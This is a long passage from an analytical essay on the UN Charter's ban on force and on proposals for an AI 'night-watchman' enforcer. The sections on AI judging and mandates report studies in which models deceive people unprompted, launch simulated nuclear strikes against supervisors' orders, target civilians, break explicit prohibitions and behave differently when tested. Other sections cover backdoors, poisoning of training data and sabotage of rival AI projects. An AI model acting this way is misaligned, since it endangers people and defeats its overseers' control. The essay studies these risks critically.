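Eight weeks later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its leader. They called the strikes pre-emptive. According to DW, their grounds included restricting Iran's ballistic missile programme and ending its support for terrorist groups. Neither ground involves an attack that Iran was about to launch. Under the Nicaragua judgment, arming foreign groups is not an armed attack, and the Charter does not forbid states to build missiles. The strikes would count as self-defence only if Article 51 were read to cover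 dangers well before they become imminent.

The legal grounds that Washington has offered for its largest unauthorised operations have varied a good deal.

| Operation | Main ground the United States gave | Approach to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Panama, 1989 | Self-defence, to protect American citizens | Reported afterwards; vetoed a critical draft |
| Iraq, 2003 | Permission in earlier Council resolutions | Sought a new resolution, then withdrew the draft |
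| Iran, June 2025 | Self-defence, including defence of Israel | Reported under Article 51 |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Law enforcement, with no argument from the Charter | No report under Article 51 |
| Iran, February 2026 | "Pre-emptive" action against missiles and support for armed groups | No authorisation |

Most lawyers who commented on the February attack thought it unlawful. David Crane, the founding chief prosecutor of the UN-backed war crimes court for Sierra Leone, writes in JURIST's *The US Helped Build the Rules-Based Order. Now It's Breaking It* that neither of the Charter's exceptions covered the operations in Venezuela or Iran. He considers it aggression to remove a foreign leader by force without legal justification, and adds that Congress had approved neither operation. He also thinks the two leaders' departure may well help peace, and wants people to welcome the outcome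 while condemning the means. That position is coherent, but it gives a government little reason to obey the rule next time, because the government can expect praise for the result.

*How Multilateral Powers Can Still Save the World Order*, written by diplomats and published by Just Security, focuses more on the risk of imitation by other states. It argues that the United States has made killing or seizing leaders seem normal by using force to change the leadership of two countries in under two months. The Heinrich Böll Foundation reports that some Iranians saw the attack on their country as their last hope of liberation after their government violently suppressed protests in January. It also warns against treating either operation as a humanitarian intervention, because President Trump had never shown serious concern for the local population.

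The fighting continued after the first strikes, largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, and led to the April vetoes over merchant shipping. The enforcing state had been able to kill Iran's leader in a day, but it could not keep open the strait its allies depended on. The United States later blockaded Iran by sea, and the blockade was still in place when the Heinrich Böll Foundation published its commentary.

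Washington did not seek the Council's approval for either operation. The Hungarian Institute of International Affairs observes that the United States could not have intervened in Venezuela or Iran if it had needed that approval. In the bargaining example, asking is worthwhile only when approval helps the superpower more than the delay and concessions hurt it. By 2026 the American government seemed to value approval very little. It had announced in January that it would stop taking part in 31 UN bodies, and it was promoting a rival institution, the Board of Peace. During the General Assembly in September, Rubio said, "We will never put the international order above the interests of the US" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Post-World War II norms cannot fix today's problems*). If Krisch is right that law makes dominance easier to maintain, this policy will eventually make American dominance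 harder to maintain, though other states have so far done very little to penalize it.

### The defence of American primacy

The United States has also used its power to uphold the rules. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait and, at Suez in 1956, forced two of its allies to leave Egypt. It protects dozens of allies that might otherwise have armed themselves more heavily. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, gave up secret nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. For eighty years the US Navy has done more than any other navy to keep the main sea routes open, including for countries that paid nothing towards this.

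The Washington Examiner's *A multipolar world would be disastrous for international security* (2026) defends this record against two Yale law professors, Aslı Bâli and Samuel Moyn, who had welcomed the end of American dominance. It argues that states act in their own interest, and that expecting them to cooperate when nobody restrains them is an idealist's mistake. The argument is strongest for places where a local power would probably attack if American forces left. But it also applies to the United States, because if states behave well only under restraint, a state that nobody can restrain will not always behave well. In January 2026, President Trump's threats to invade Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, led people to discuss the collapse of NATO, the alliance that is supposed to protect the island.

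A defender could answer that the United States was an imperfect guardian, but that without American power it might have invaded fewer countries while other states invaded more. Nobody can measure that directly, and Monteiro's count of American wars leaves out any wars between other states that American power prevented.

Terry argues in *The Abandonment of the Ban on the Use of Force* that Western governments began to erode the ban in the late 1990s by intervening in breach of Article 2(4), and that other states, above all Russia, then felt free to reject legal limits openly. President Putin's use of the Kosovo precedent supports the claim about Russia. It is harder to accept that the erosion began in the late 1990s, because Franck had already declared the ban dead in 1970, and Kosovo was hardly a worse breach than the invasions of Hungary in 1956 or Panama in 1989.

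In the 1990s the leading violator of the rule against force no longer had an equal. During the Cold War each superpower could point to the other's invasions, and each publicised the other's breaches and armed its victims. Afterwards the United States was both the main enforcer of the rule and the state best placed to ignore it, so its breaches did more to discredit enforcement. Those breaches do not fully explain Russia's conduct, because Moscow had reasons for wanting to control Ukraine that had nothing to do with Western precedents, and it might well have invaded under some other pretext.

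### Would several great powers do better?

The Munich Security Conference reports that scholars still disagree about whether the unipolar period has ended and the world now has two great powers, several or none. But many of them expect power to become more evenly spread. Manulak (2026) argues in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World* that a world of several great powers may allow the UN to overcome structural barriers that have kept it from providing collective security.

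Claude's condition is a good reason to take the idea seriously. If China, India, the European states and others came closer to the United States in strength, a coalition could put real pressure on any one of them. Governments would gain less by acting alone and have more reason to seek agreement. In the bargaining example, raising the cost of acting alone from 1 to 3 moved the result from 8 back to 6.

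The UN's experience in 2026 is less encouraging. Guterres said in September that the Security Council was paralysed because the superpowers were divided. Several strong states can overcome a violator only if they are willing to act together, and each may prefer not to interfere in the others' regions. Eurasia Review's *Multipolarity Is Not Multilateralism* distinguishes having several powerful states from having general rules that bind them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers coordinated to divide up Africa with no African delegates present. China, Russia and the United States have each since claimed privileges that they deny to smaller countries.

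The veto would also need attention, since each new permanent member could use it to block action. Parsi's *There is No New World Order Without a Reformed UNSC* describes an AI simulation of a proposal to give permanent seats to Brazil, Germany, India and Japan. In the simulation, the average time to reach a decision grew from 28.5 days to 42.1 over the next five decades, and use of the veto rose by more than 60 per cent. Such precise figures deserve little trust over fifty years, but one would expect slower decisions and more vetoes. Parsi proposes letting two-thirds of the General Assembly overturn a veto that too few other Council members support.

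Power could also be spread among several AI systems. Two equally strong systems, one American and one Chinese, would not meet Claude's condition, because neither could overcome the other. Five or six might, if the others could disable any one of them without a war and if their owners would let them. Each owner would have to let its system act against a friend, and the permanent members of the Security Council have seldom been willing to act against their friends there.

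## Could an AI judge breaches accurately and impartially?

Before acting, an AI enforcer would have to decide who had broken the rules, regardless of who owned the system. It would have to establish facts, such as who fired first or who controlled an armed group, and interpret the relevant rule. If a state claimed self-defence or rescue, the system would also have to judge whether the force was necessary and proportionate.

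Disputed facts have been the most common difficulty in judging breaches. Nine of the twenty verdicts in the comparison of four possible rules on force depended on them. In the Nicaragua case, judges who had studied the same evidence disagreed about whether the Nicaraguan government was behind the weapons reaching El Salvador. An AI system might settle many questions of that kind if it had access to satellite images, intercepted messages and shipping records. But a state can refuse access to evidence, as Albania did when it refused to let Britain collect the mines off Corfu, which lay in Albanian waters.

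Weighing is the hardest task, because knowing the facts does not settle it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, want AI systems to follow the law and use its methods, but they write that current systems cannot make the complex value judgements that reasoning from earlier cases requires, though they expect this to improve. Better reasoning would make the weighing more consistent, but it could not supply a standard that states have never agreed on.

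In the plainest cases, such as the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, everyone could see who had invaded, so a better judge would have changed nothing. Accurate judgement matters more in cases like Kosovo or the strikes on Islamic State in Syria, where governments had conflicting interests and also disagreed about the law.

### Reading a treaty

Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties, later practice that shows they agree on the meaning, and other relevant rules that bind them. Under Article 32, the interpreter may also consult the negotiating records, mainly when the other steps leave the meaning obscure or lead to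 an absurd result.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines whether AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could apply these rules. The agents it considers would serve a state but refuse instructions that breach a designated treaty. An enforcer would have to interpret treaties in the same way. The article finds no legal bar to this, since the Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty. It argues that even if a machine cannot act in good faith, this would only make the rules harder for it to apply. It also suggests that the reasoning is not too complex for AI, and that gathering evidence of how states have applied a treaty would probably be more difficult.

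In ordinary English, the word "force" in Article 2(4) could include crippling economic pressure. The Charter's preamble speaks of "armed force", which suggests that Article 2(4) also means armed force, though one could reply that the drafters would then have written "armed" there too. The 1970 declaration and the defeat of Brazil's proposal at San Francisco both favour the narrower meaning. A current language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could probably work through these arguments, partly because textbooks already set them out.

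Later practice can even override the Charter's plain words. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, so on a literal reading China's abstention in November 1990 defeated the resolution that authorised force to free Kuwait. But the Council had long accepted that an abstention does not block a decision, and the International Court of Justice approved this practice in 1971. An AI enforcer given only the Charter's text would have found no valid authorisation.

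Evidence of practice is also easy to corrupt. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that produced as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to get them into language models' training data. Later tests found that leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. A government that expected a border dispute could spend years publishing invented incidents and protests. The article suggests that agents rely only on authenticated records. That would be feasible for a new treaty, but practice under the Charter consists of eighty years of votes, speeches and military operations, and somebody would have to decide which of them to include.

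Even with reliable evidence, a text may have several reasonable readings. *Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes the best reading, which a neutral judge would choose, from a merely defensible one that a lawyer might choose to suit a client. It expects states to want AI agents that favour their own interests to some degree. The parties to a trade treaty might tolerate the resulting differences in interpretation, but they could hardly do so over Article 51. Supporters of the American "unwilling or unable" doctrine consider it a defensible reading of that article, while opponents consider it an excuse for bombing weak states. The paper proposes attaching a human tribunal to the treaty to rule on real disputes and, in advance, on hypothetical ones, so that the agents would have decisions to follow.

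### Why custom is harder

Much of the law on force, including the definition of an armed attack and the rule of non-intervention, is custom and has no treaty text to interpret. A judge has to look at what governments do, say and protest about, and establish both that they generally follow a practice and that they regard it as law.

Human judges have often been casual about how they identify customary international law. *The Illusion of Gold-Digging* (2024), a chapter on interpreting state practice, opens with the accusation that custom is "mere assertion", a creation of the courts. Lando's *The Limits of Deduction in the Identification of Customary International Law* reports that scholars also disagree about method. A court can collect evidence of what states do and believe, deduce a rule from a more general one, or simply assert it. The International Court of Justice used some deduction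 in the Nicaragua case, when it treated non-intervention as a consequence of sovereign equality.

AI might be better at collecting evidence of state practice. *Large Language Models and International Law* (Deeks and Hollis, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Harlan Cohen, who wrote in 2012 that looking at the practice of two hundred states seemed impractical if not impossible. Language models learn from far more material than a law library holds, some of it in languages that Western courts seldom read, so they could take small states' views into account. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) demonstrates part of this task, using a model to classify governments' positions on war with Iraq from their UN speeches and cite passages to support its classifications. The model counted France as an opponent partly because the French speech warned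 against "unilateral preventive action".

*Treaty-Following AI* reports, however, that when Deeks and Hollis tested language models on customary international law, the models described the correct method but did not use it. Their statements of the law were plausible, but further questions revealed that they had searched the general literature and relied on sources such as reports by non-profit organisations, instead of examining the acts and statements of governments. That would be a serious fault in a judge, though newer models may search better than those of early 2025. Better searching would not remove another danger Deeks and Hollis identify, which is that if governments learn that AI answers influence the law, they have a reason to fill the internet with their preferred version of it.

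Even with the right sources, an AI would have to decide which states' practice counts and how to interpret it. After American forces captured Maduro, several American allies avoided the legal question, which may reflect acceptance, indifference or fear of the United States. Lawyers sometimes give extra weight to the states that a rule affects most. For the law on force, those could be the countries that most often send troops abroad or the countries where those troops are sent.

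Identifying a peremptory norm requires even more evidence, because the system would also have to show that states accept that no agreement can set the rule aside. Governments rarely say anything so specific. The system could not just copy the International Law Commission's list of these norms, because the Commission never tested the list against its own criteria.

An enforcer would also change the evidence it relied on, because if it blocked most breaches, there would be few reactions to breaches to study. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the actions of state-run agents, perhaps hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions per agent each year, could count as state practice. The system would then in effect be citing its own conduct as proof of what the law is. The paper expects counting these actions to stabilise interpretation but concedes that the idea is contentious.

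### Answers that change with the language

A judge should give the same answer to the same question in any language, but current models do not. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, half taking Russia's side and half taking Ukraine's. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 scores. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the Ukrainian side from average agreement with the Russian side, so results could range from −100 (complete agreement with Ukraine's side) to +100 (complete agreement with Russia's).

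| Language of the question | Average balance of the three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models' answers favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, but by very different amounts. Chupilkin also matched languages to the countries where they are official. Countries whose languages produced answers more favourable to Russia tended to give Ukraine less support in UN votes, with a modest correlation of 0.38 across 183 countries. Among 41 donors, they also tended to give less aid relative to the size of their economies, with a stronger correlation of −0.71.

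Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the models' training text in many languages, but did not trace any of it. Another possible explanation, for languages like Sango in which little text exists, is that a model can only partly interpret a statement and so gives it a score near the middle. This explains the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian poorly, since both languages have plenty of text.

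Models show a similar pattern on disputes between the United States and China. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested each proposition along with its reverse, so that a model that agreed with everything would score as neutral. In 19,712 responses across two languages, every model, including those built in the United States, leaned further towards China in Mandarin. The developer's home country, the language and the issue mattered about equally.

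Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked models about East Asian disputes in four languages and found that the answers reflected both a model's training and the language of the question. The language also influenced answers to factual questions with one verifiable answer, so it affects fact-finding as well as opinions. Chupilkin cites earlier work by Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel on how a user's language affects ChatGPT's estimates of conflict deaths, which anyone judging proportionality would need.

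A judge is biased if the verdict changes when something irrelevant changes, such as the language of the question or the name of the country. An AI enforcer could check for language bias by asking itself each question in a hundred languages and comparing the answers. This would expose inconsistency but would not show which answer was right. Averaging the answers would not solve the problem, because the average would reflect the texts the system had learned from, including propaganda. An even balance between the two sides of a dispute would also be the wrong target. Russia's invasion of Ukraine breached Article 2(4), so a system that treated the two sides' legal claims as equally good would be wrong about the law.

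### Exams and war games

Language models do fairly well on some tests of legal knowledge. In *LegalBench.PT* (2025), a set of exam-style questions on Portuguese law, eight models scored between 75 and 91 per cent on public international law, though that section was small and not very diverse. In *LEXam* (2025), which uses questions from 340 law exams, a Gemini model scored 55.2 per cent on public law when there were four possible answers but only 12.4 per cent when there were 32. The model also did better in English than in German. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that models tended to do better in languages whose grammar is closer to English.

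Models have improved since those tests, but examiners set questions they think they know the answers to. No published study seems to have tested whether language models can judge the legality of a particular use of force. Deeks and Hollis list five possible uses of language models, including assessing whether specific acts are legal, but their experiments covered two of the others. Chupilkin's test statements include the claim that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO. However, "justified" can mean more than "lawful", and the overall scores combine responses to that claim with responses to questions about sanctions and Western weapons.

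Researchers could test impartiality directly without much difficulty. They could give a model the evidence from an invented border war, ask for a verdict under Articles 2(4) and 51, then swap the countries' names and ask again. If the verdict depended on the names, the model would be unfit to judge. The cases would have to be new, because models' training data already includes the famous judgments and criticism of them.

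Researchers have more often had models play governments or commanders. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also tolerated more civilian harm in later turns. But these results concern the law on how wars are fought, which is separate from the law on whether a state may use force at all.

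*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The taboo on nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating, though they rarely launched a strategic nuclear attack. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the violence, but they never gave way or withdrew. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. This is a problem for the night-watchman proposal, in which the watchman is supposed to keep the peace mainly by warning. However, a leader might respond differently to an overwhelmingly stronger watchman than to a rival.

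*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier war game that showed the same tendency. Five models each played eight countries through a 14-day crisis, and all five models escalated. A model playing a president may partly be imitating the leaders in the books it learned from, and an enforcer would have different training and instructions. Still, models that can pass an exam on the law may break the law when they are in command.

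### Keeping to a mandate

An accurate judge could still be dangerous if it did more than its instructions allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reviews a 2025 study of 12 models, including o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5. In simulations, models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisors' commands. Stronger reasoning did not reduce these risks.

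*Treaty-Following AI* cites other research in which models broke clear prohibitions in their instructions when these conflicted with what they treated as their main goals. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

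Tighter drafting might have restrained NATO in Libya, but it does much less to restrain a system that ignores limits it can state correctly. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so testing may miss this fault too. The night-watchman proposal assumes that developers will have solved this problem before anyone builds the watchman. The results from 2025 and 2026 show that it had not yet been solved in the systems tested, though they do not rule out a later solution.

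### Fair, and accepted as fair

Supporters of an AI enforcer can reply that they mean a system far more capable than GPT-5.2. A superintelligence could read every document in the original language and compare each case with all its earlier decisions. It would have no nationality, unlike the American judge in the Nicaragua case, who accepted his own country's claim of self-defence. States could also test it on thousands of invented disputes before appointing it. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties to a treaty might test agents until the answers satisfied everyone, even if nobody could confirm how the agents reached them. People already accept rulings from human judges without being able to confirm how the judges reached them.

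The reply is convincing about consistency but less so about checking the system's reasons. Researchers can measure how much a verdict changes with the language or the country's name, so developers can probably train much of that effect away. But training on human approval can make a model more persuasive without making it right more often. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a very skilled legal reasoner might produce flawed justifications that nobody could detect, so a more capable judge would be harder to supervise.

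The other objection is that states have rarely deferred even to judges they thought fair. Each UN member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions in cases to which it is a party. In 2004 the Court told the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not informed of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush wanted state courts to comply. But in a 2008 ruling that Deeks and Hollis cite, the US Supreme Court held that the Charter's words were not an instruction to American courts. Texas executed one of the men that August without the review.

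The objection goes too far, because some states have obeyed judgments about territory they held by force. Libya had occupied the Aouzou Strip, on its border with Chad, since 1973. In 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded the strip to Chad, and Libyan troops left within four months. But both governments had agreed to go to court, and Chad had already beaten the Libyan army in 1987, so Libya gave up less than it might seem. The United States had much more to lose in the Nicaragua case, and it withdrew from the proceedings.

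States would have to trust an AI judge before they agreed to build it. Once it was built, a dominant enforcer could impose its verdicts on a state that rejected them, but a government that thought the verdicts were rigged would still have a reason to evade or sabotage the system. Even a perfect record might not earn states' trust. Kolt (2026) observes in *Superintelligence and Law* that legal theories often base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins, which an AI judge would lack.

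A system can therefore be impartial without being accepted as impartial. A system that applied Article 2(4) correctly to the invasion of Ukraine would rule against Russia whatever language it was asked in, and the Russian government would probably call it a Western instrument. A biased system might be accepted more easily if it gave each government, in that government's own language, an answer close to what the government already believed. It could seem fair to all of them until it had to act on one of those answers.

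## Who would control an AI enforcer, and could its rules be changed?

Even an AI judge that every government trusted would apply rules that somebody had written. The Charter gives each permanent member a veto over enforcement and over amendments. Under the scheme in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, no government could veto enforcement to let an invasion proceed once the watchman was running. But the major powers would have to agree on the watchman's specification before anyone built it, and each could refuse to agree until the text suited it.

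The author imagines that the major powers would first negotiate a compromise about the watchman's duties, similar to the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. They would then watch the training closely enough to be sure that the system had learned the agreed text and contained no backdoor, a hidden flaw that only its builder could exploit. The author is not sure that so much openness is possible, but thinks it reasonable to hope for about half as much.

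| Question | The Charter | The night-watchman proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Four great powers drafted the text, and 50 states negotiated over it | The major powers |
| Who can block enforcement? | Any of the five permanent members, case by case | Nobody, except through exceptions written into the specification |
| Who settles unclear cases? | No single body | A panel, or the watchman itself by simulating a panel or a bargain |
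| Who can change the rules? | Two-thirds of all members, including all five permanent members | The major powers, by consensus |

### The veto moves into the drafting

A permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to shield an invader whenever a case comes up. Under the proposal, a major power would have to foresee which invasions it would want to shield and get exceptions for them written into the specification. The possible exception for Taiwan would have the same effect as a single Chinese veto cast in advance.

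For most states, written exceptions would be an improvement on the veto, because a veto can protect an invasion anywhere, while a written exception exposes only the places it covers. East Timor was a quiet Portuguese colony in 1970, and a specification drafted that year would probably not have exempted an Indonesian invasion of it.

But a written exception does not lapse when its sponsor loses interest. The Soviet Union signed a friendship treaty with Iraq in 1972 and might have wanted its new partner exempted. By 1990 Moscow no longer wished to protect Iraq, so it let the Security Council act over Kuwait. An exception written in 1972 would have kept an enforcer out of Kuwait unless the powers had already amended it. A government also has to cast each veto in public and, since 2022, face a debate in the General Assembly, whereas a written exception would protect its partner without any further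 public act.

China cannot know today whether the United States would fight for Taiwan, and that doubt probably helps to deter an attack. If an AI enforcer were certain to act everywhere except Taiwan, China would know that the strongest actor in the world would stand aside. The drafters would also have to decide whether American forces could still help defend Taiwan. If the enforcer treated their help as ordinary force between states and blocked it, Taiwan would be worse off than with no enforcer at all.

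The author is optimistic about the bargaining because the American states managed something similar in 1787. They disagreed about the slave trade and about how to share seats in Congress, but they all wanted a union and found compromises. The slave-trade compromise makes the precedent less reassuring, because it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and could not be amended until that year. The enslaved people it harmed had no delegates at the convention, and Taiwan's people would probably have no say in the bargaining either. The wider conflict over slavery ended in civil war. The slave-trade clause did have an expiry date, though, and Congress's ban took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed. The drafters of a specification could put a similar date on every exception.

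Verifying an AI enforcer has no close counterpart in the Charter, which governments could read in full before signing. A trained AI system's behaviour may depart from its written instructions. To check the training, rivals would need close access to the most advanced AI project in the world, and what they learned might help them build a competitor. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this conflict between openness and security as a familiar obstacle to arms control. It also notes that, long after any inspection, parties would have to confirm that the systems in use still had the agreed instructions. A commenter on the night-watchman post pointed to some experiments in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changed its conduct in unrelated areas. The commenter inferred that a watchman would end up with values beyond its job, and that governments could not rely on it to be politically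 neutral.

### Who settles unclear cases?

The Charter names no final interpreter. The Security Council, the General Assembly and each government interpret it for themselves, and the International Court of Justice can give a binding answer only to states that have accepted its authority. The night-watchman proposal would fill this gap with a group that could rule on unclear duties, as courts do with statutes. The group could consist of people, AI systems or people with AI advisers. The proposal does not specify who would appoint the group's members, and governments would fight over those appointments.

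The author also suggests letting the watchman resolve doubts itself by simulating a named panel of people and following the agreement they would reach. That would be quick, but governments couldn't question a simulated panel as they could a real one. The people simulated might disown the result. Governments with good models of their own could also run the simulation before the negotiations and pick a panel whose answers they prefer.

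The other suggestion is for the watchman to work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their power. The author admits that this needs better specification, but even a well-specified formula would write into the rules the advantage that a strong state now gets from what it could obtain without a deal. In 2016, for example, an arbitral tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over much of the South China Sea, in a case brought by the Philippines. A bargain weighted by power would probably have favored China. It would also be unclear which kind of power counted, because armies would matter much less once the watchman had made them useless for conquest.

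### Changing the text

Article 108 of the Charter requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of all members to ratify it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Amendments have taken effect only three times, in 1965, 1968 and 1973, and each changed numbers of seats or votes. The first enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. In the Assembly's 1963 vote, France and the Soviet Union opposed it, and Britain and the United States abstained. All four ratified it within two years, under pressure from the many newly independent states. Great powers that can block a change do not always do so, at least when the change leaves their own privileges alone.

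The watchman proposal would let the major powers change the rules by consensus. Article 108 of the UN Charter also requires the consent of all five permanent members, but they cannot amend the Charter unless two-thirds of UN members ratify the change. Under the proposal, if only the United States and China counted as major powers, they could agree to remove a small country's protection and no other state could block them. This seems to me a worse flaw than the risk of deadlock, because small states have the most to gain from a ban on invasion.

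The author would not name the United States and China in the amendment rule, because that could preserve their status for ever. Names in the UN Charter have already gone out of date. Article 23 still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members, and other articles still refer to the "enemy" states of the Second World War, although world leaders resolved in 2005 to delete those references. Governments worked around the outdated text without amending it when the People's Republic took China's seat in 1971 and Russia took the Soviet one in 1991. An AI enforcer trained to resist changes to its aims might not allow such workarounds. But if the rule named no states, someone would have to decide which ones were major powers in 2060.

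Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) imagines such systems travelling with spacecraft to police distant colonies. It warns that a code that is too broad and too hard to update may close off moral and social progress, while bad actors will evade or rewrite one that is too narrow or too easy to update. Forethought gives the example of a new prohibition that takes effect if everyone votes for it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty to ban the development of superintelligence, likewise lets any party block a change to its main text. Giving everyone a veto protects small states from a deal between large ones, but it makes mistakes in the original text very hard to correct.

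### Installing it lawfully

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so an agreement between the United States and China could not place Brazil under a watchman's authority. Under Article 103, members' Charter duties also prevail over their duties under other treaties. To act lawfully, the founders would therefore need the consent of every state in which the watchman might act, an authorisation from the Security Council, or an amendment to the Charter.

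An amendment is the only one of these that could permanently bind unwilling states, since it applies to all members once enough have ratified it. The San Francisco conference recorded that a state could leave the UN if it found an amendment unacceptable. Leaving would do little to help such a state here, because the AI enforcer would presumably keep policing it.

A commenter on the night-watchman post thought that one of the two most likely ways to get a watchman was for a single country to gain a decisive lead and launch one without asking anyone. Each use of force would then have to comply with the Charter individually.

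| Act by one state's watchman, without the target's consent | Charter basis if the Council has authorised nothing |
|---|---|
| Destroying an invader's weapons during an attack, at the victim's request | Collective self-defence |
| Destroying them weeks before the invasion | Disputed, since it needs a broad reading of "imminent" |
| Stopping a genocide inside another state | None that most governments accept |
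| Disabling a rival's data centre to prevent a second superintelligence | None, because training a model is not an armed attack |

A watchman controlled by one country could therefore lawfully perform its central duty, at least once an attack had begun, but it could not lawfully protect its own monopoly, which the proposal considers essential to keeping the peace.

The owner might try to solve this by getting other states to sign a treaty afterwards. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the Charter's principles. That rule would clearly cover an ultimatum to accept the watchman or lose one's army. A state normally loses the right to challenge a treaty if it goes along with it for long enough, but the Convention does not apply this limit to treaties obtained by the threat or use of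 force.

In 1973, in a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland, the International Court of Justice confirmed that an agreement made under threat of force is void, but it would not act on a vague accusation without evidence. The rule also does not cover economic pressure. Nineteen states had wanted the Convention to include it, but settled for a declaration condemning it. The enforcer's owner could therefore offer trade, technology or protection in return for a signature, and the treaty would not be void merely because the other state knew how strong the owner was. But it would be hard to distinguish that knowledge from a threat when the owner could disarm anyone at any moment.

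The Security Council can sometimes resolve doubts about a settlement's legality. In June 1999 Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo to end NATO's unauthorised bombing. The Council endorsed the arrangements the next day and gave the international presence in Kosovo its own legal basis. But China and Russia would veto a similar resolution for an AI enforcer built to dominate them.

### Sabotage as enforcement

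Some proposals to limit AI raise the same legal problem even though they don't involve a watchman. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position. If so, a state that tried to launch a watchman alone should expect sabotage before it finished, because its project would be a bid for AI dominance.

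Bombing a data centre is plainly a use of force. Covertly sabotaging a training run might not be, though it could still violate the target state's sovereignty. The closest precedent for striking a facility because of what it may later produce is Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the UN Security Council condemned.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a legal basis. Its Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions", including military strikes, against a state that is developing superintelligence or is about to. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require acting first. It also sets limits that the Libya resolution lacked. The attacking state must publish its target and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or change a regime.

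Parties to such a treaty would have consented in advance, which would give strikes on them a better legal footing. But Article XII also covers states that never joined and states that have withdrawn. The parties' promise not to treat a strike as aggression cannot bind those states. Article 51 allows self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not one. The annotations cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran and the air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. These show that governments carry out such attacks but don't settle whether they are legal. The writers say they are not well versed in international law.

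The draft's institutions differ somewhat from the Charter's. The five permanent members keep reserved seats on a fifteen-member council but lose the veto, because decisions need only a majority. However, a party may strike before the council votes, and the council reviews the strike afterwards, so in practice the states with the means to use force would decide when to use it.

### Borders that nobody can move

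A perfectly enforced ban on force would protect unjust borders as reliably as just ones. For years India asked Portugal to give up Goa, a colony on India's western coast, but Portugal refused to discuss it. In December 1961 Indian troops took the territory in two days. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft UN Security Council resolution calling for withdrawal, and most of the world soon accepted the result. Portugal recognised it only after its dictatorship fell in 1974. An AI enforcer would have stopped the Indian troops, and Goans might have waited another thirteen years for colonial rule to end.

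An enforcer would also affect disputes that never lead to war. Suppose one state holds a province that another claims, and the province is worth 10 to each. A war would do each side damage worth 2, and each would have an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 3 from fighting (half of 10, minus 2), so both would do better with any settlement that gives the claimant between 3 and 7. Once an enforcer makes war impossible, the claimant can no longer fight for the province, and the holder can keep all 10 by refusing to negotiate. The holder will give up land only in return for something else it wants.

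A reader of the night-watchman post asked what would replace war as a last resort, and thought that keeping present property rights, without war, would be a reasonable answer on Earth. But powers that expected to do worse under this arrangement than without a watchman might refuse to join, so negotiators would have to settle many hard questions at the start rather than later. Unclaimed resources in space have no present property rights to use as a starting point.

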